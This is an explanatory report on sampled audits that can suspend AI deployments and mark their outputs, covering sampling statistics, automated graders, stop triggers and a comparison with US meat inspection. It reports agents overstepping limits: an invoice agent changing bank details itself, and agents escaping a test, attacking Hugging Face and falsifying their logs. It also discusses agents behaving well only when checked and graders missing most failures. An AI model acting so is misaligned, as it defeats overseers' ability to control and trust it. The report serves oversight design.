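# Sampled audits with the power to suspend AI deployments and mark their outputs

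## What a sampled audit with the power to stop consists of

A sampled audit checks only some of a system's operations, chosen by a stated rule. Meat inspectors and product certifiers have long combined such checks with the power to halt production or withdraw a label. An auditor with similar powers over AI could examine what a deployed system does in everyday use, suspend all or part of it after finding a failure, and label the outputs that people should no longer rely on. Parts of this power exist in law and in company practice, but nobody appears to hold all of it over a leading AI model yet.

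A company might process its supplier invoices with an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement and has direct access to tools such as file systems, browsers and outside services. The agent matches each invoice to an order and prepares the payment. If a supplier's bank details have changed, it must flag the change to a clerk and stop. Every Friday an auditor draws 50 of the week's 4,000 completed tasks at random and reads the full record of each: what the agent looked up, which tools it used and what it altered. In one task, the agent changed the bank details itself. The new details are correct, so the payment looks normal. The auditor switches off the agent's access to supplier records, leaves the invoice matching running, and labels the whole week's work "unchecked". The finance department then holds all pending payments until a clerk has checked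 the bank details.

The week's invoices are part of the agent's *live operations*, meaning what a system does for real users or on real systems rather than in a test. The forbidden edit is an *observed failure*, which is a confirmed breach of a stated standard, seen in the sample or in an incident. A *trigger* is the rule that links observed failures to a suspension. This auditor's trigger was strict, since a single edit was enough. A *suspension* is a temporary halt to all or part of a deployment. Its *scope* is how much halts, from one session or one tool up to a customer group, a whole model or the whole company; here it was one tool. The label "unchecked" is a *mark*, which shows other people the audit status of an output. The finance department's refusal to pay is a *hold*, which keeps a marked output out of use until someone has checked it. The agent gets its access back once the *restart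 conditions* are met. For example, the company might have to make the edit impossible without a clerk's approval, and the auditor might have to read a fresh sample and find no similar breach.

Many agent failures leave no trace in the final output but show up in the steps that led to it, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), which recommends that experts regularly inspect a sample of those step-by-step records by hand. This is why the auditor in this example reads the record as well as the result. Developers can also use an automated grader, a second AI model instructed to look for certain failures, to go through far more records than any person could. But such a grader looks only for failures that somebody has thought of in advance. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool for finding the others. It picks out behaviour that is unusually common in one group of agents and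 shows it to a human reviewer. In three test settings, this cut the review effort to between a sixth and a twenty-third of what uniform sampling needed. So there is a case for aiming the sample at likely failures, but also for leaving part of it random, because a targeted sample gives no fair estimate of how common failures are.

The line between live operations and tests is less firm than the definition implies. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out onto the open internet during an internal test of their hacking abilities, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A sample drawn only from customers' work would not have included any of this activity.

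### Four other powers

Of the powers discussed here, only a test before release can keep a dangerous system from reaching anybody. Outside evaluators have done most of their work at this stage, as the research organisation GovAI notes in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). After release, however, developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it, and users find new uses for it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that these changes may make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want every audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those no longer hold.

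A duty to report incidents can reveal rare events that a sample of ordinary work would almost certainly miss, but it depends on someone in the company recognising the incident for what it is. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A report also doesn't stop a system by itself. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law has dealt with halting machines, finds that state AI statutes in the United States impose duties of reporting, assessment or disclosure but don't give anyone the power to interrupt a running system.

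A fine takes money from the company, but on its own it leaves the system running and the faulty outputs in circulation. A regulator can impose one long after the company has retired the system, and no user loses service. Fines can also be used to enforce an order to stop. For example, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for ignoring a demand to restrict or withdraw the model.

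A permanent ban suits a system that no repair would make acceptable. When the US Federal Trade Commission found that the photo company Everalbum had trained face-recognition models on pictures collected without proper consent, it ordered the company in 2021 to delete both the models and the underlying face data. An order only to stop collecting pictures would have let Everalbum keep the models it had trained on them. Because a permanent ban cannot be reversed, a mistaken one does lasting harm, and an authority should want firm evidence before imposing one.

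A suspension can rest on thinner evidence because it can be lifted. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, within days of the second crash and before anyone had established the cause. It let the aircraft return in November 2020, after specifying the repairs each one needed before its next flight. According to Perez, AI governance has no counterpart to this sequence of halt, investigation, fix, validation and conditional return. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after two crashes, whereas an auditor who reads a sample of ordinary work every week has a chance of finding a breach while it is still harmless. Marks cover the outputs the system produced before it was suspended, which a halt does not affect.

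A *false stop* is the suspension of a system that met the standard. It harms the operator and its customers without improving safety. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the order, objecting that the department had treated every rig as though it were as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The halt was a false stop for any rig that was safe, because the order covered too many rigs.

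### What there is to switch off

Suspension is technically simplest for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. (Brundage and colleagues include models up to a year behind the state of the art.) Such a model consists of its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run it. Many developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access through a provider's servers, which receive customers' requests over the internet and send back answers. The company that controls the servers can therefore cut off one customer, one function or everybody. Once a developer has published the weights, copies run on other people's machines and can't all be stopped from one place.

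Agents are harder to stop cleanly, even on a provider's own servers. A halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and somebody has to find and close each one. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke an agent's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which take away its permissions or tools, as the invoice auditor did.

### Where the force of a stop comes from

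The technical means to stop an AI system are of little use if nobody has the authority to use them. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories classify about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. In 632 cases a stop had been possible but absent, and in 506 of those the missing element was legal authority rather than technical means. These figures need some care because a database of harms will contain few successful stops, and because Perez counted deepfakes spread through platforms as legal gaps, which raises the legal share. For agents and for physical harm, the technical means were more often missing. Still, the authority to stop a system is a separate problem from the ability to do so, and the source of that authority depends on who the auditor is.

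Company staff get their authority from their employer. On a Toyota assembly line, any worker may pull the andon cord to halt the factory, and nobody may punish the worker for it. Inside auditors know the system best and can act fastest, but their employer can withdraw their authority. They may also go easy on colleagues to avoid seeming to slow them down, as Apollo Research argued in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023). Apollo is an outside evaluator and has an interest in making this argument, though it is hard to dispute. The law can strengthen the employee's position. California requires its oil refineries to guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of a unit the authority to order one.

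A hired firm has only the powers its contract gives it. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four outside assessors, who may see unreleased versions of models, source code and monitoring systems, among other things. Such contracts usually grant access. A month earlier, Rosenbacke and colleagues had observed that no laboratory had yet described who outside the company could stop anything. They propose that the same kind of contract include a short, published list of actions the outsider may halt, and that the outsider be paid from a fund to which all the laboratories contribute. A company could still break such a contract or let it expire, but it could not easily break it unnoticed.

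A private body can also get its power from a mark of approval that others require. It cannot switch off anyone's machine, but it can withdraw the mark, and customers, insurers or business partners may then stop dealing with the company. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread about them, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. A government licence gives such a body more secure authority and subjects it to oversight. According to *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* by UA.News, a California state report of November 16, 2026 proposes licensed "independent verification organizations" that would assess AI models and pass their unredacted findings to regulators. State officials would have the power to order a halt, and the legislature would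 first have to approve the scheme.

Statutes differ in how much they allow government inspectors to do. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court to do it. The environmental regulator may issue its own order for up to sixty days where a lawsuit is impracticable. The FAA's grounding order took effect at once, with no court involved. Legal authority also does not give an agency the capacity to check. The US government's testing centre for AI has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Private auditors could read the samples while an official keeps the power to stop the deployment, but this works only if the official acts on what the auditors find.

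### Five questions for any such power

Perez takes a stop apart into what someone can technically interrupt, who may do it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. A sampled audit also needs a rule for gathering the evidence and a way of dealing with work that has already left the building. Five questions cover the ground:

1. What does the auditor sample? The answer includes who keeps the records. During the July 2026 incident, agents falsified their own activity logs, so a log that an agent can edit is poor material for an audit.
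2. What counts as a failure, and how many failures lead to a suspension? A good answer also covers missing evidence. The Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898 told drivers who had run over a warning charge on the rail to treat the absence of any further signal as a signal of danger.
3. Who may stop what? A name on paper is not enough here; Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has ever used or tested "a claim, not a fact".
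4. Which outputs receive a mark, and does the mark bring a hold with it? Someone has to choose a *look-back window*, the period before the failure whose outputs count as suspect. For the invoices it was a week.
5. How does operation resume, and who decides that the restart conditions are met?

The closest published design for AI developers answers most of these questions, though it audits research and development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors sample pieces of a laboratory's work, some at random and some because of signs of trouble, and question the responsible staff without AI help to check that they understand what they have built. One critical gap in knowledge is enough for a failing grade. The laboratory must then pause every release that depends on the work, including internal use, and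 after repeated failures the responsible unit loses its right to release anything. The company's own engineering and research leaders enforce the pause while the auditors monitor compliance. If the interview does not take place in time, the work goes on administrative hold, much as the railway treated silence. Each audited piece of work carries a status, such as "conditional pass" or "appeal pending", but a customer would see no mark on the finished model's outputs. Staff may appeal to a review board, and the restrictions generally stay in force during the appeal. The restrictions end when the auditors have verified the remedy.

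## How many samples an auditor needs and when a failure should trigger a stop

The auditor of the invoice agent reads 50 of the week's 4,000 tasks. Even if all 50 are clean, the agent may have made forbidden edits in the 3,950 unread tasks. Statistical methods can set an upper limit on how common such edits are, and can give the chance that a particular trigger stops a good system or leaves a bad one running. Statisticians developed most of these methods for factories and hospitals, long before anyone applied them to AI.

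### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction $p$ of its operations and the auditor draws $n$ of them at random. Each draw is clean with probability $1-p$, so the whole sample is clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The auditor looks for the failure rate that would give a clean sample only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

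The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small $p$, the logarithm of $1-p$ is about $-p$. At any failure rate above 3/n, more than 95 percent of samples would contain a failure, so an auditor who sees none can rule out those rates with 95 percent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. It credits the rule to the statistician James Hanley and limits it to samples above 30. For smaller samples, the exact expression is safer. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives an upper limit of 13.9 percent after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8 percent after 50.

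If Friday's audit finds no faults, the week's invoices could therefore still include up to about 230 faulty ones. After 3,000 samples without a fault, the upper limit on the fault rate falls to 0.1 percent, but at 50 samples a week this takes 60 weeks, and the auditor may not be entitled to combine the results from those weeks. The US agricultural rules on sampling, *7 CFR Part 43*, define a lot as units made "under essentially the same conditions". By that standard, an update to the agent's model or instructions starts a new lot, and the count of fault-free samples returns to zero.

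Anyone who reports zero failures also has to give the number of samples. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had published. A developer may have rounded a small failure rate down to "0%", so that figure alone doesn't establish that nobody saw a failure.

The ceiling is also not an estimate of the rate. If the agent uses ten tools equally often and the auditor has 300 clean samples for each, every tool has a ceiling of 1 percent, but the 3,000 samples together put the overall rate below 0.1 percent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule becomes more pessimistic when people combine several such ceilings.

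### Plans that allow some failures

A company that checks a delivery of parts usually fixes two numbers in advance, the sample size $n$ and the number of failures $c$ that it will tolerate. With more than $c$ failures the delivery fails; for an AI system, this would be the trigger for a suspension. The chance of passing is the chance of seeing $c$ failures or fewer, as NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* sets out in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology:

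$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{d=0}^{c} \binom{n}{d}\, p^d (1-p)^{n-d}$$

Suppose a failure rate of 0.1 percent is acceptable and one of 1 percent is not. If an auditor checks 300 samples and stops the system for any failure, a system that fails 1 percent of the time passes with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent. But a system that fails 0.1 percent of the time passes with probability $0.999^{300}$, or about 74 percent, so the auditor would stop an acceptable system about one time in four.

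| Samples | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at 0.1% | Chance of passing at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 74% | 5% |
| 300 | 1 | 96% | 20% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 5% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 5% |

Allowing one failure in the same 300 samples nearly removes false stops but lets one in five bad systems pass. Only a larger sample reduces both errors. The smallest fixed plan that keeps each error at or below 5 percent needs 628 samples and allows two failures. Quality engineers call the two errors the producer's risk and the consumer's risk, because a false stop hurts the supplier and a wrong pass hurts the customer. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* treats a plan as an agreement that serves both supplier and customer.

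The larger sample can reduce the total work. In the factory scheme that NIST describes, a failed lot is inspected in full, much as the finance department holds a suspect week of invoices until a clerk has checked them. For a week of 4,000 tasks at the acceptable rate, the plan with 628 samples requires an average of about 715 readings, compared with about 1,260 for the plan with 300 samples, because the smaller sample more often triggers an unnecessary full check.

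### Stopping early

A plan with a fixed number of samples wastes effort when the answer is clear after a few. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that takes one sample at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough (*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, 1945). After each sample, the auditor divides the probability of the results so far at the bad rate by their probability at the good rate.

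When the auditor tests a failure rate of 1 percent against 0.1 percent, each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.01/0.001, or 10, and each clean sample multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. With 5 percent errors on both sides, the auditor suspends the system when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and clears it when the ratio falls to 1/19. One failure brings the ratio to at most 10, which is too low to suspend the system. A second failure at sample $n$ brings it to $100 \times 0.991^{\,n-2}$, which is at least 19 if $n$ is no more than 185. With no failures, the ratio reaches 1/19 after 326 samples. A single failure before then delays clearance to sample 581 if no second one follows.

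A system with the acceptable failure rate has a 72 percent chance of getting through its first 326 samples without a failure, which lets it finish in about half the 628 samples that the fixed plan needs. A system with the bad failure rate has a 55 percent chance of being suspended by sample 185. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer samples on average at either of these failure rates. At failure rates in between, where neither passing nor suspending the system is clearly right, the test can run longer than a fixed plan.

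An auditor cannot get this advantage by checking a fixed plan early. Suppose an auditor suspends the system whenever a system with the acceptable failure rate of 0.1 percent would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing at least as many failures so far. One failure within the first 51 samples meets this condition, and so do two within the first 355. Each of these rules on its own stops an acceptable system less than 5 percent of the time. But each check is another chance to stop an acceptable system through bad luck, so an auditor who applies both rules has an 8.6 percent chance of a false stop by sample 355. Adding the rules for three and four failures raises the chance to about 13 percent by sample 1,370. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking for long enough is certain to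 reject a good system.

Anytime-valid tests let the auditor check the results as often as they like. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets on failures, at odds that would be fair or worse than fair if the system met the standard. If the system does meet the standard, the stake can grow by luck but not on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the audit runs. In general, an auditor who waits for a stake of $1/\alpha$ before stopping the system has at most a chance of $\alpha$ of a false stop. Wald's ratio can serve as the stake. With a threshold of 20 instead of 19, a second failure leads to a suspension if it comes within 179 samples instead of 185, a small loss of sensitivity in return for being able to check at any time.

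*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tried such a test on services that secretly divert some requests to a different model. With 30 percent of requests diverted, the test needed an average of 28 queries to detect a model of another size from the same family and 68 to detect an unrelated model. When the only change was in how randomly the same model picks its words, the test flagged it in under 1 percent of 200-query runs.

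A long clean record makes any running total slower to flag a system that deteriorates after an update. After 1,000 clean samples, the stake has shrunk to about 0.0001, and it would take six failures in quick succession to reach 20. Zhou and colleagues address this by splitting the stake over many possible starting points, so that earlier clean samples never shrink all of it. They tested their methods on a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. Its answers agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall but only 58 percent in the worst category. An auditor program that used earlier results to choose its next cases increasingly sampled the weak categories, and it could stop and raise the alarm after far fewer cases than a plan fixed in advance.

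A provider with hundreds of customer groups would have to run many such tests at once, and each would add to the chance of a false stop. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) works on merging the separate tests into one that stays valid as a whole. Repeating the audit every week also adds to the chance of a false stop, which considerably affects how often a whole deployment would be suspended over a year.

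### How many failures come before the first catch

The *detection lag* is the time, or the number of failures, between the first failure and the first one the auditor catches. If the auditor samples 1 percent of operations, it has a 99 percent chance of missing each failure and a probability of $0.99^k$ of missing all of $k$ failures. The auditor has an even chance of having caught at least one after 69 failures, and a 95 percent chance after 299. On average, it misses 99 failures before catching one, so the look-back window has to be long enough to cover them.

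The lag in days depends on how often the system fails. 69 failures take less than 17 hours at 100 failures a day, but 69 weeks at one a week. The delay before the auditor reads the sample adds to this lag. An auditor who reads on Fridays will discover a Monday failure four days late, even if it is in the sample.

The 3/n ceiling depends on how many operations the auditor reads, whereas the detection lag depends on the share of all operations that the auditor reads. A provider with 3,000 clean samples from a billion outputs could truthfully state that fewer than one in a thousand fails, which still allows almost a million failures. Because the sample covers only 3 outputs in a million, about 231,000 failures would have to occur before the auditor had an even chance of catching one. Raising the sampled share to 10 percent would cut that number to 7, but no human staff could read 100 million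 records.

### When an AI model does the reading

An automated grader can check every output, but its mistakes then become the main problem because real failures are much rarer than clean outputs. Suppose 100 of a million outputs are real failures, and a grader catches all of them but also flags 0.5 percent of the clean outputs. That adds about 5,000 false alarms, so only about 2 percent of its flags are real failures.

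The false-alarm rate is higher still for some tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. The model matched 61 of the 70 pairs that humans had judged similar and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 they had judged dissimilar, a false-alarm rate of 3.2 percent. At that rate, a million clean outputs would produce about 32,000 false flags.

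If the auditor only wants to know how common failures are, a formula published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 can correct for the grader's mistakes. Let $f$ be the share of outputs that the grader flags, $s_e$ its sensitivity (the share of real failures that it flags), $s_p$ its specificity (the share of clean outputs that it leaves alone) and $p$ the true failure rate. Flags come partly from failures and partly from clean outputs, and solving for $p$ gives the correction, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it:

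$$f = s_e\,p + (1-s_p)(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{f + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1}$$

In the example, $f$ is 0.0051, $s_p$ is 0.995 and $s_e$ is 1, and the formula gives 100 failures in a million. In practice the auditor must estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled outputs, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader can barely distinguish failures from clean outputs, because the denominator is then close to zero.

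When failures are rare, the estimate is unstable even with an excellent grader. If the auditor assumes a specificity of 0.996 instead of 0.995, the same flags yield an estimate of 1,100 failures, and at 0.994 the estimate is negative. To estimate the false-alarm rate with a standard error of 1 in 100,000, people would have to label about 50 million clean outputs.

Checking the 5,100 flags by hand is far easier. At five minutes each, this takes 425 hours, or about a week for eleven reviewers, and it replaces an uncertain estimate with a list of confirmed failures. A suspension needs such a list anyway, because an operator who loses a service will want to see the evidence. With the formula alone, an auditor can infer that failures have probably become more common but can't identify which outputs failed.

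Checking the flags doesn't reveal what the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI agents that handle transactions for real users and found that the automated grader recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. It flagged nothing in one batch of conversations. Without independent human labels, nobody can work out any limit on the true failure rate from a flag rate of zero, and the correction formula fails here too. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found that even automated detectors that followed their own rules correctly could give an incomplete or misleading picture of an agent's record.

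Even if a grader that reads every output missed four failures in five at random, it would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the first 14. A perfect human reader of a 1 percent sample would reach that chance only after 299 failures. But the grader's misses are probably not random. If it fails to recognise one kind of breach, it is likely to overlook the next hundred of the same kind, and only someone who reads outputs regardless of the grader's flags will find them.

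Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, reaches a similar conclusion about product changes at software companies. Once a company releases changes based on automated scores alone, it stops measuring how those changes work for users, so it cannot notice when the scores stop predicting this. He proposes running a full experiment on a random fraction of the approved changes.

### Aiming the sample without losing the estimate

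An auditor who samples purely at random will mostly review outputs that were never likely to fail. The auditor can draw risky outputs more often and still get a fair estimate, provided that every output has a known chance of selection above zero. The auditor then counts each failure in the sample as one divided by its chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes an online platform that measures its harmful content this way. A machine-learning score determines each item's chance of selection but is not used to judge whether the item breaks the rules. A language model makes that judgement, and people check its labels.

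Suppose a risk score flags 10,000 of a million outputs, and these contain 80 of the 100 failures. An auditor who reads 3,000 outputs at random has a 26 percent chance of seeing any failure. An auditor who instead reads 2,000 from the flagged group and 1,000 from the rest can expect to find about 16. Because the auditor read one in five of the flagged outputs, each failure found there counts as five, so 16 failures give an estimate of 80 for the group.

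The estimate is less reliable for the other 990,000 outputs, which contain 20 failures. The auditor reads one in 990 of them, so will usually see no failures and estimate zero. About one time in fifty, the auditor finds a failure, which counts as 990. Although these estimates are right on average, nearly every one is wrong, and after a thousand clean readings there could be almost 3,000 failures. Risk-weighted sampling works well for the dangers that the risk score captures. For the rest, the auditor must rely on the 3/n rule with a smaller $n$.

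### Related sessions

All these calculations assume that each sample is a separate piece of evidence. *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, from the British standards body BSI, states that failures must occur randomly and independently. If one condition may cause several failures in an item, the standard advises inspectors to count the item once, as good or bad, rather than count each failure.

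Outputs from the same session share a user, a task and often an early mistake, so they are not independent. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of outputs per session and $\rho$ measures how similar they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 3,000 outputs from 300 sessions and $\rho = 0.5$, the divisor is 5.5, so the sample is equivalent to about 545 independent outputs and the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.55 percent. If the outputs of a session always fail or succeed together, the sample is equivalent to only 300 independent outputs. For an agent, it therefore makes sense to sample whole sessions and count each as one item.

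Published AI tests often don't fit the independent model either. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* cites an OpenAI result from repeated attempts at one task, and a report on Google's Gemini that counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Neither count can be used as $n$ in the formulas.

### Rare, catastrophic and coordinated failures

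Random sampling suits failures that are common enough to appear in a sample and mild enough that the first few do little harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the limits of sampling in tests before release, and the same arithmetic applies to live samples. At a failure rate of 1 percent, 138 clean results halve the odds that a system is at that rate rather than at half of it, and 458 cut the odds to a tenth. For rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean results are too few to halve the odds in the same comparison.

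For a failure that happens once in a million operations, the auditor would need 3 million clean samples to rule out a higher rate, and a service with a billion operations would still produce a thousand such failures. If each failure is a catastrophe, the detection lag alone disqualifies the method, because at a 1 percent sampling rate 69 would have to happen before the auditor had an even chance of catching one.

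Researchers are looking for ways to find rare behaviour without reading every transcript. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for steering a model towards transcripts that show a chosen behaviour and that the model might plausibly produce without steering. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely individual queries are to elicit the behaviour and extrapolates to much larger numbers of queries. Its forecasts depend on future queries resembling past ones. The paper also warns that searching only for the worst case can find behaviour too rare to occur in use and miss behaviour that does occur.

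Coordinated failures are hard to catch in time, even when the sample includes them. A random sample of 1 percent of all sessions, internal tests included, would almost certainly have included a session from at least one of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But the sessions failed together, so an auditor who read the sample weekly could have found the evidence only after the damage. A record from a joint operation may also look harmless on its own.

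The sample-size calculation would fail for an agent that behaves well only when it expects a check, because its clean record would be little evidence of how it behaves in the rest of its work. An auditor can reduce this problem by drawing the sample after the work is done, so the agent can't tell while working which sessions will be checked. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which calculates risk limits for agents from audit results, gives a related warning that its certificates hold only under assumptions the audit doesn't test.

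### Rate triggers and single-failure triggers

A *rate trigger* suspends a system when the samples show that it fails more often than the standard allows. Wald's test and the fixed plans are rate triggers, and so is the Salmonella sampling plan for US meat plants, which allows a set number of positive samples. Rate triggers suit mistakes that any large operation occasionally makes, such as matching an invoice to the wrong order. A *single-failure trigger* suspends the system after one confirmed failure. The invoice auditor used this kind of trigger for changes to bank details.

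Whether one failure should trigger a stop depends on what the standard permits. If it permits one failure in a thousand, a single failure in 300 samples is weak evidence of a breach. An auditor who suspends on it will stop a system that fails at exactly the permitted rate about a quarter of the time. If the standard permits no failures, one confirmed failure is a breach by definition, and a false stop can come only from an error in the confirmation. If auditors didn't distinguish between these two kinds of standard, an operator could defend a forbidden act by pointing out how rarely it happens.

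Kaur adds a statistical reason to take a single failure seriously when failures are rare. She compares a clean test of 520 prompts with one that contains a single harmful output, and asks which better distinguishes a given harm rate from half that rate. At a rate of 1 percent, the clean test provides 1.4 times as much evidence as the test with one harmful output. At 1 in 100,000, the test with one harmful output provides about 266 times as much evidence as the clean test. A failure that the auditor can reproduce also proves that the system is capable of it, and no number of clean samples can disprove that.

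One system can have both triggers. The invoice agent might lose its access to supplier records after a single forbidden edit, but be suspended for wrong matches only when they become too frequent. A customer's complaint or an incident report can also set off the single-failure trigger before the auditor has checked the sample.

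## Meat plants, where inspectors tag product and stop the line

US meat inspectors work for the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), or for state agencies acting on its behalf. They can hold products, mark them and stop production. Both single observations and repeated sampling failures have been triggers for action. An inspector may hold a rack of hams because of one drip of condensation. A 1996 rule also called for withdrawing inspectors from any plant that failed a Salmonella sampling plan three times in a row, but a court struck down that provision in 2001. Despite inspectors' powers, a plant with a long record of violations caused an outbreak in 2024 that killed ten people.

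### Why a plant needs the mark

Under the Federal Meat Inspection Act, a plant may sell meat to consumers only if the meat has passed inspection and carries the mark "inspected and passed". Inspectors must refuse the mark if unsanitary conditions have left the meat *adulterated*, the legal term for meat that is contaminated or may have become so in the plant. The plant must destroy adulterated meat.

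A plant cannot apply the mark without an assigned inspector, so FSIS can stop production by withdrawing its inspectors. It doesn't have to close the building and, unlike a US workplace inspector, doesn't have to ask a court first. An AI model, by contrast, keeps running until somebody intervenes.

Meat without a valid mark is illegal to sell even if nothing is wrong with it. In September 2026, FSIS announced that Star Meat Delivery of North Carolina was recalling 167,639 pounds of raw pork, beef and goat. Food Safety News' *More than 83 tons of meat recalled because of fake inspections* (2026) reported that the company had produced the meat without federal inspection and that the labels bore a fake mark. Marcelo's *More than 160,000 pounds of meat bearing false USDA inspection labels recalled* (2026) reported that there were no confirmed illnesses and that the company denied using a fake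 stamp. FSIS did not have to show that the meat was unsafe. The case also shows that buyers may be unable to tell a forged mark from a real one, which is a weakness of any mark.

### From a tag to the loss of inspection

FSIS has four powers of increasing severity under the federal *Rules of Practice* (9 CFR part 500, 1999). More severe powers require a decision by a more senior official, according to FSIS's training text for inspectors, also titled *Rules of Practice* (2018).

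| Power | Effect | Who decides | Warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory control action | Holds product, bars equipment or rooms from use, slows or stops a line | Inspectors in the plant | None |
| Withholding | Denies the mark to the products of one process or of the whole plant | The inspector in charge, a frontline supervisor or the district office | None on urgent grounds, otherwise at least three business days |
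| Suspension | Removes inspectors from all or part of the plant | The district office or higher | The same as for withholding |
| Withdrawal | Ends the plant's right to federal inspection | The Administrator, who heads FSIS | A formal complaint and the chance of a hearing |

An inspector usually takes a regulatory control action by attaching a numbered tag. The plant may not move a rack of meat tagged "U.S. Retained", or use a machine or room tagged "U.S. Rejected", until it has corrected the problem. Any worker could pull a tag off, but only an FSIS employee may lawfully remove a rejection tag, and a plant that violates the terms of a control action can lose its inspectors without warning.

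An inspector may take a control action over unsanitary conditions, adulterated or mislabelled products, or inhumane handling of animals. An inspector may also act when conditions such as poor light make it impossible to tell whether a product is sound. The inspector must immediately tell the plant about the action and the reason for it, either orally or in a written *noncompliance record* that lists the tag numbers.

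Withholding and suspension affect much more of a plant's business, and whether FSIS has to give notice depends on the reason for the action. It may act without notice if the plant has shipped adulterated or mislabelled products, if conditions are dirty enough to adulterate them, or if the plant has no written sanitation procedures. It may also do so if the plant has no HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points) plan, which identifies the steps at which hazards can arise and how the plant controls them. The same is true if the plant interferes with an inspector or fails to destroy condemned meat within three days of being told to. FSIS may also suspend a plant without notice for inhumane handling or slaughter.

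FSIS must give notice when the problem is a pattern, such as recurring violations that show that the plant's HACCP plan or sanitation is inadequate. It must also give notice when a plant has failed to collect required *E. coli* samples or has failed the Salmonella standard. FSIS's *Rules of Practice and Your Role*, a set of training slides, traces this distinction to the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies act. Under the Act, an agency must explain its reasons in writing and give the holder a chance to comply before it takes away a licence, unless the violation was wilful or public health or safety requires faster action.

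In the advance notice, FSIS states which action it may take, why, and which products or processes would be affected. The plant then has three business days to contest the basis for the action or explain how it will comply, and FSIS can extend this period. The district manager may accept the plant's answer, take the action, or defer the decision to see whether the proposed corrections work. Once a withholding or suspension is in force, FSIS must tell the plant, orally and then in writing, when it took effect, why, and which products it affects. In the written notice, FSIS must also invite the plant to propose corrections and tell it of its right to appeal.

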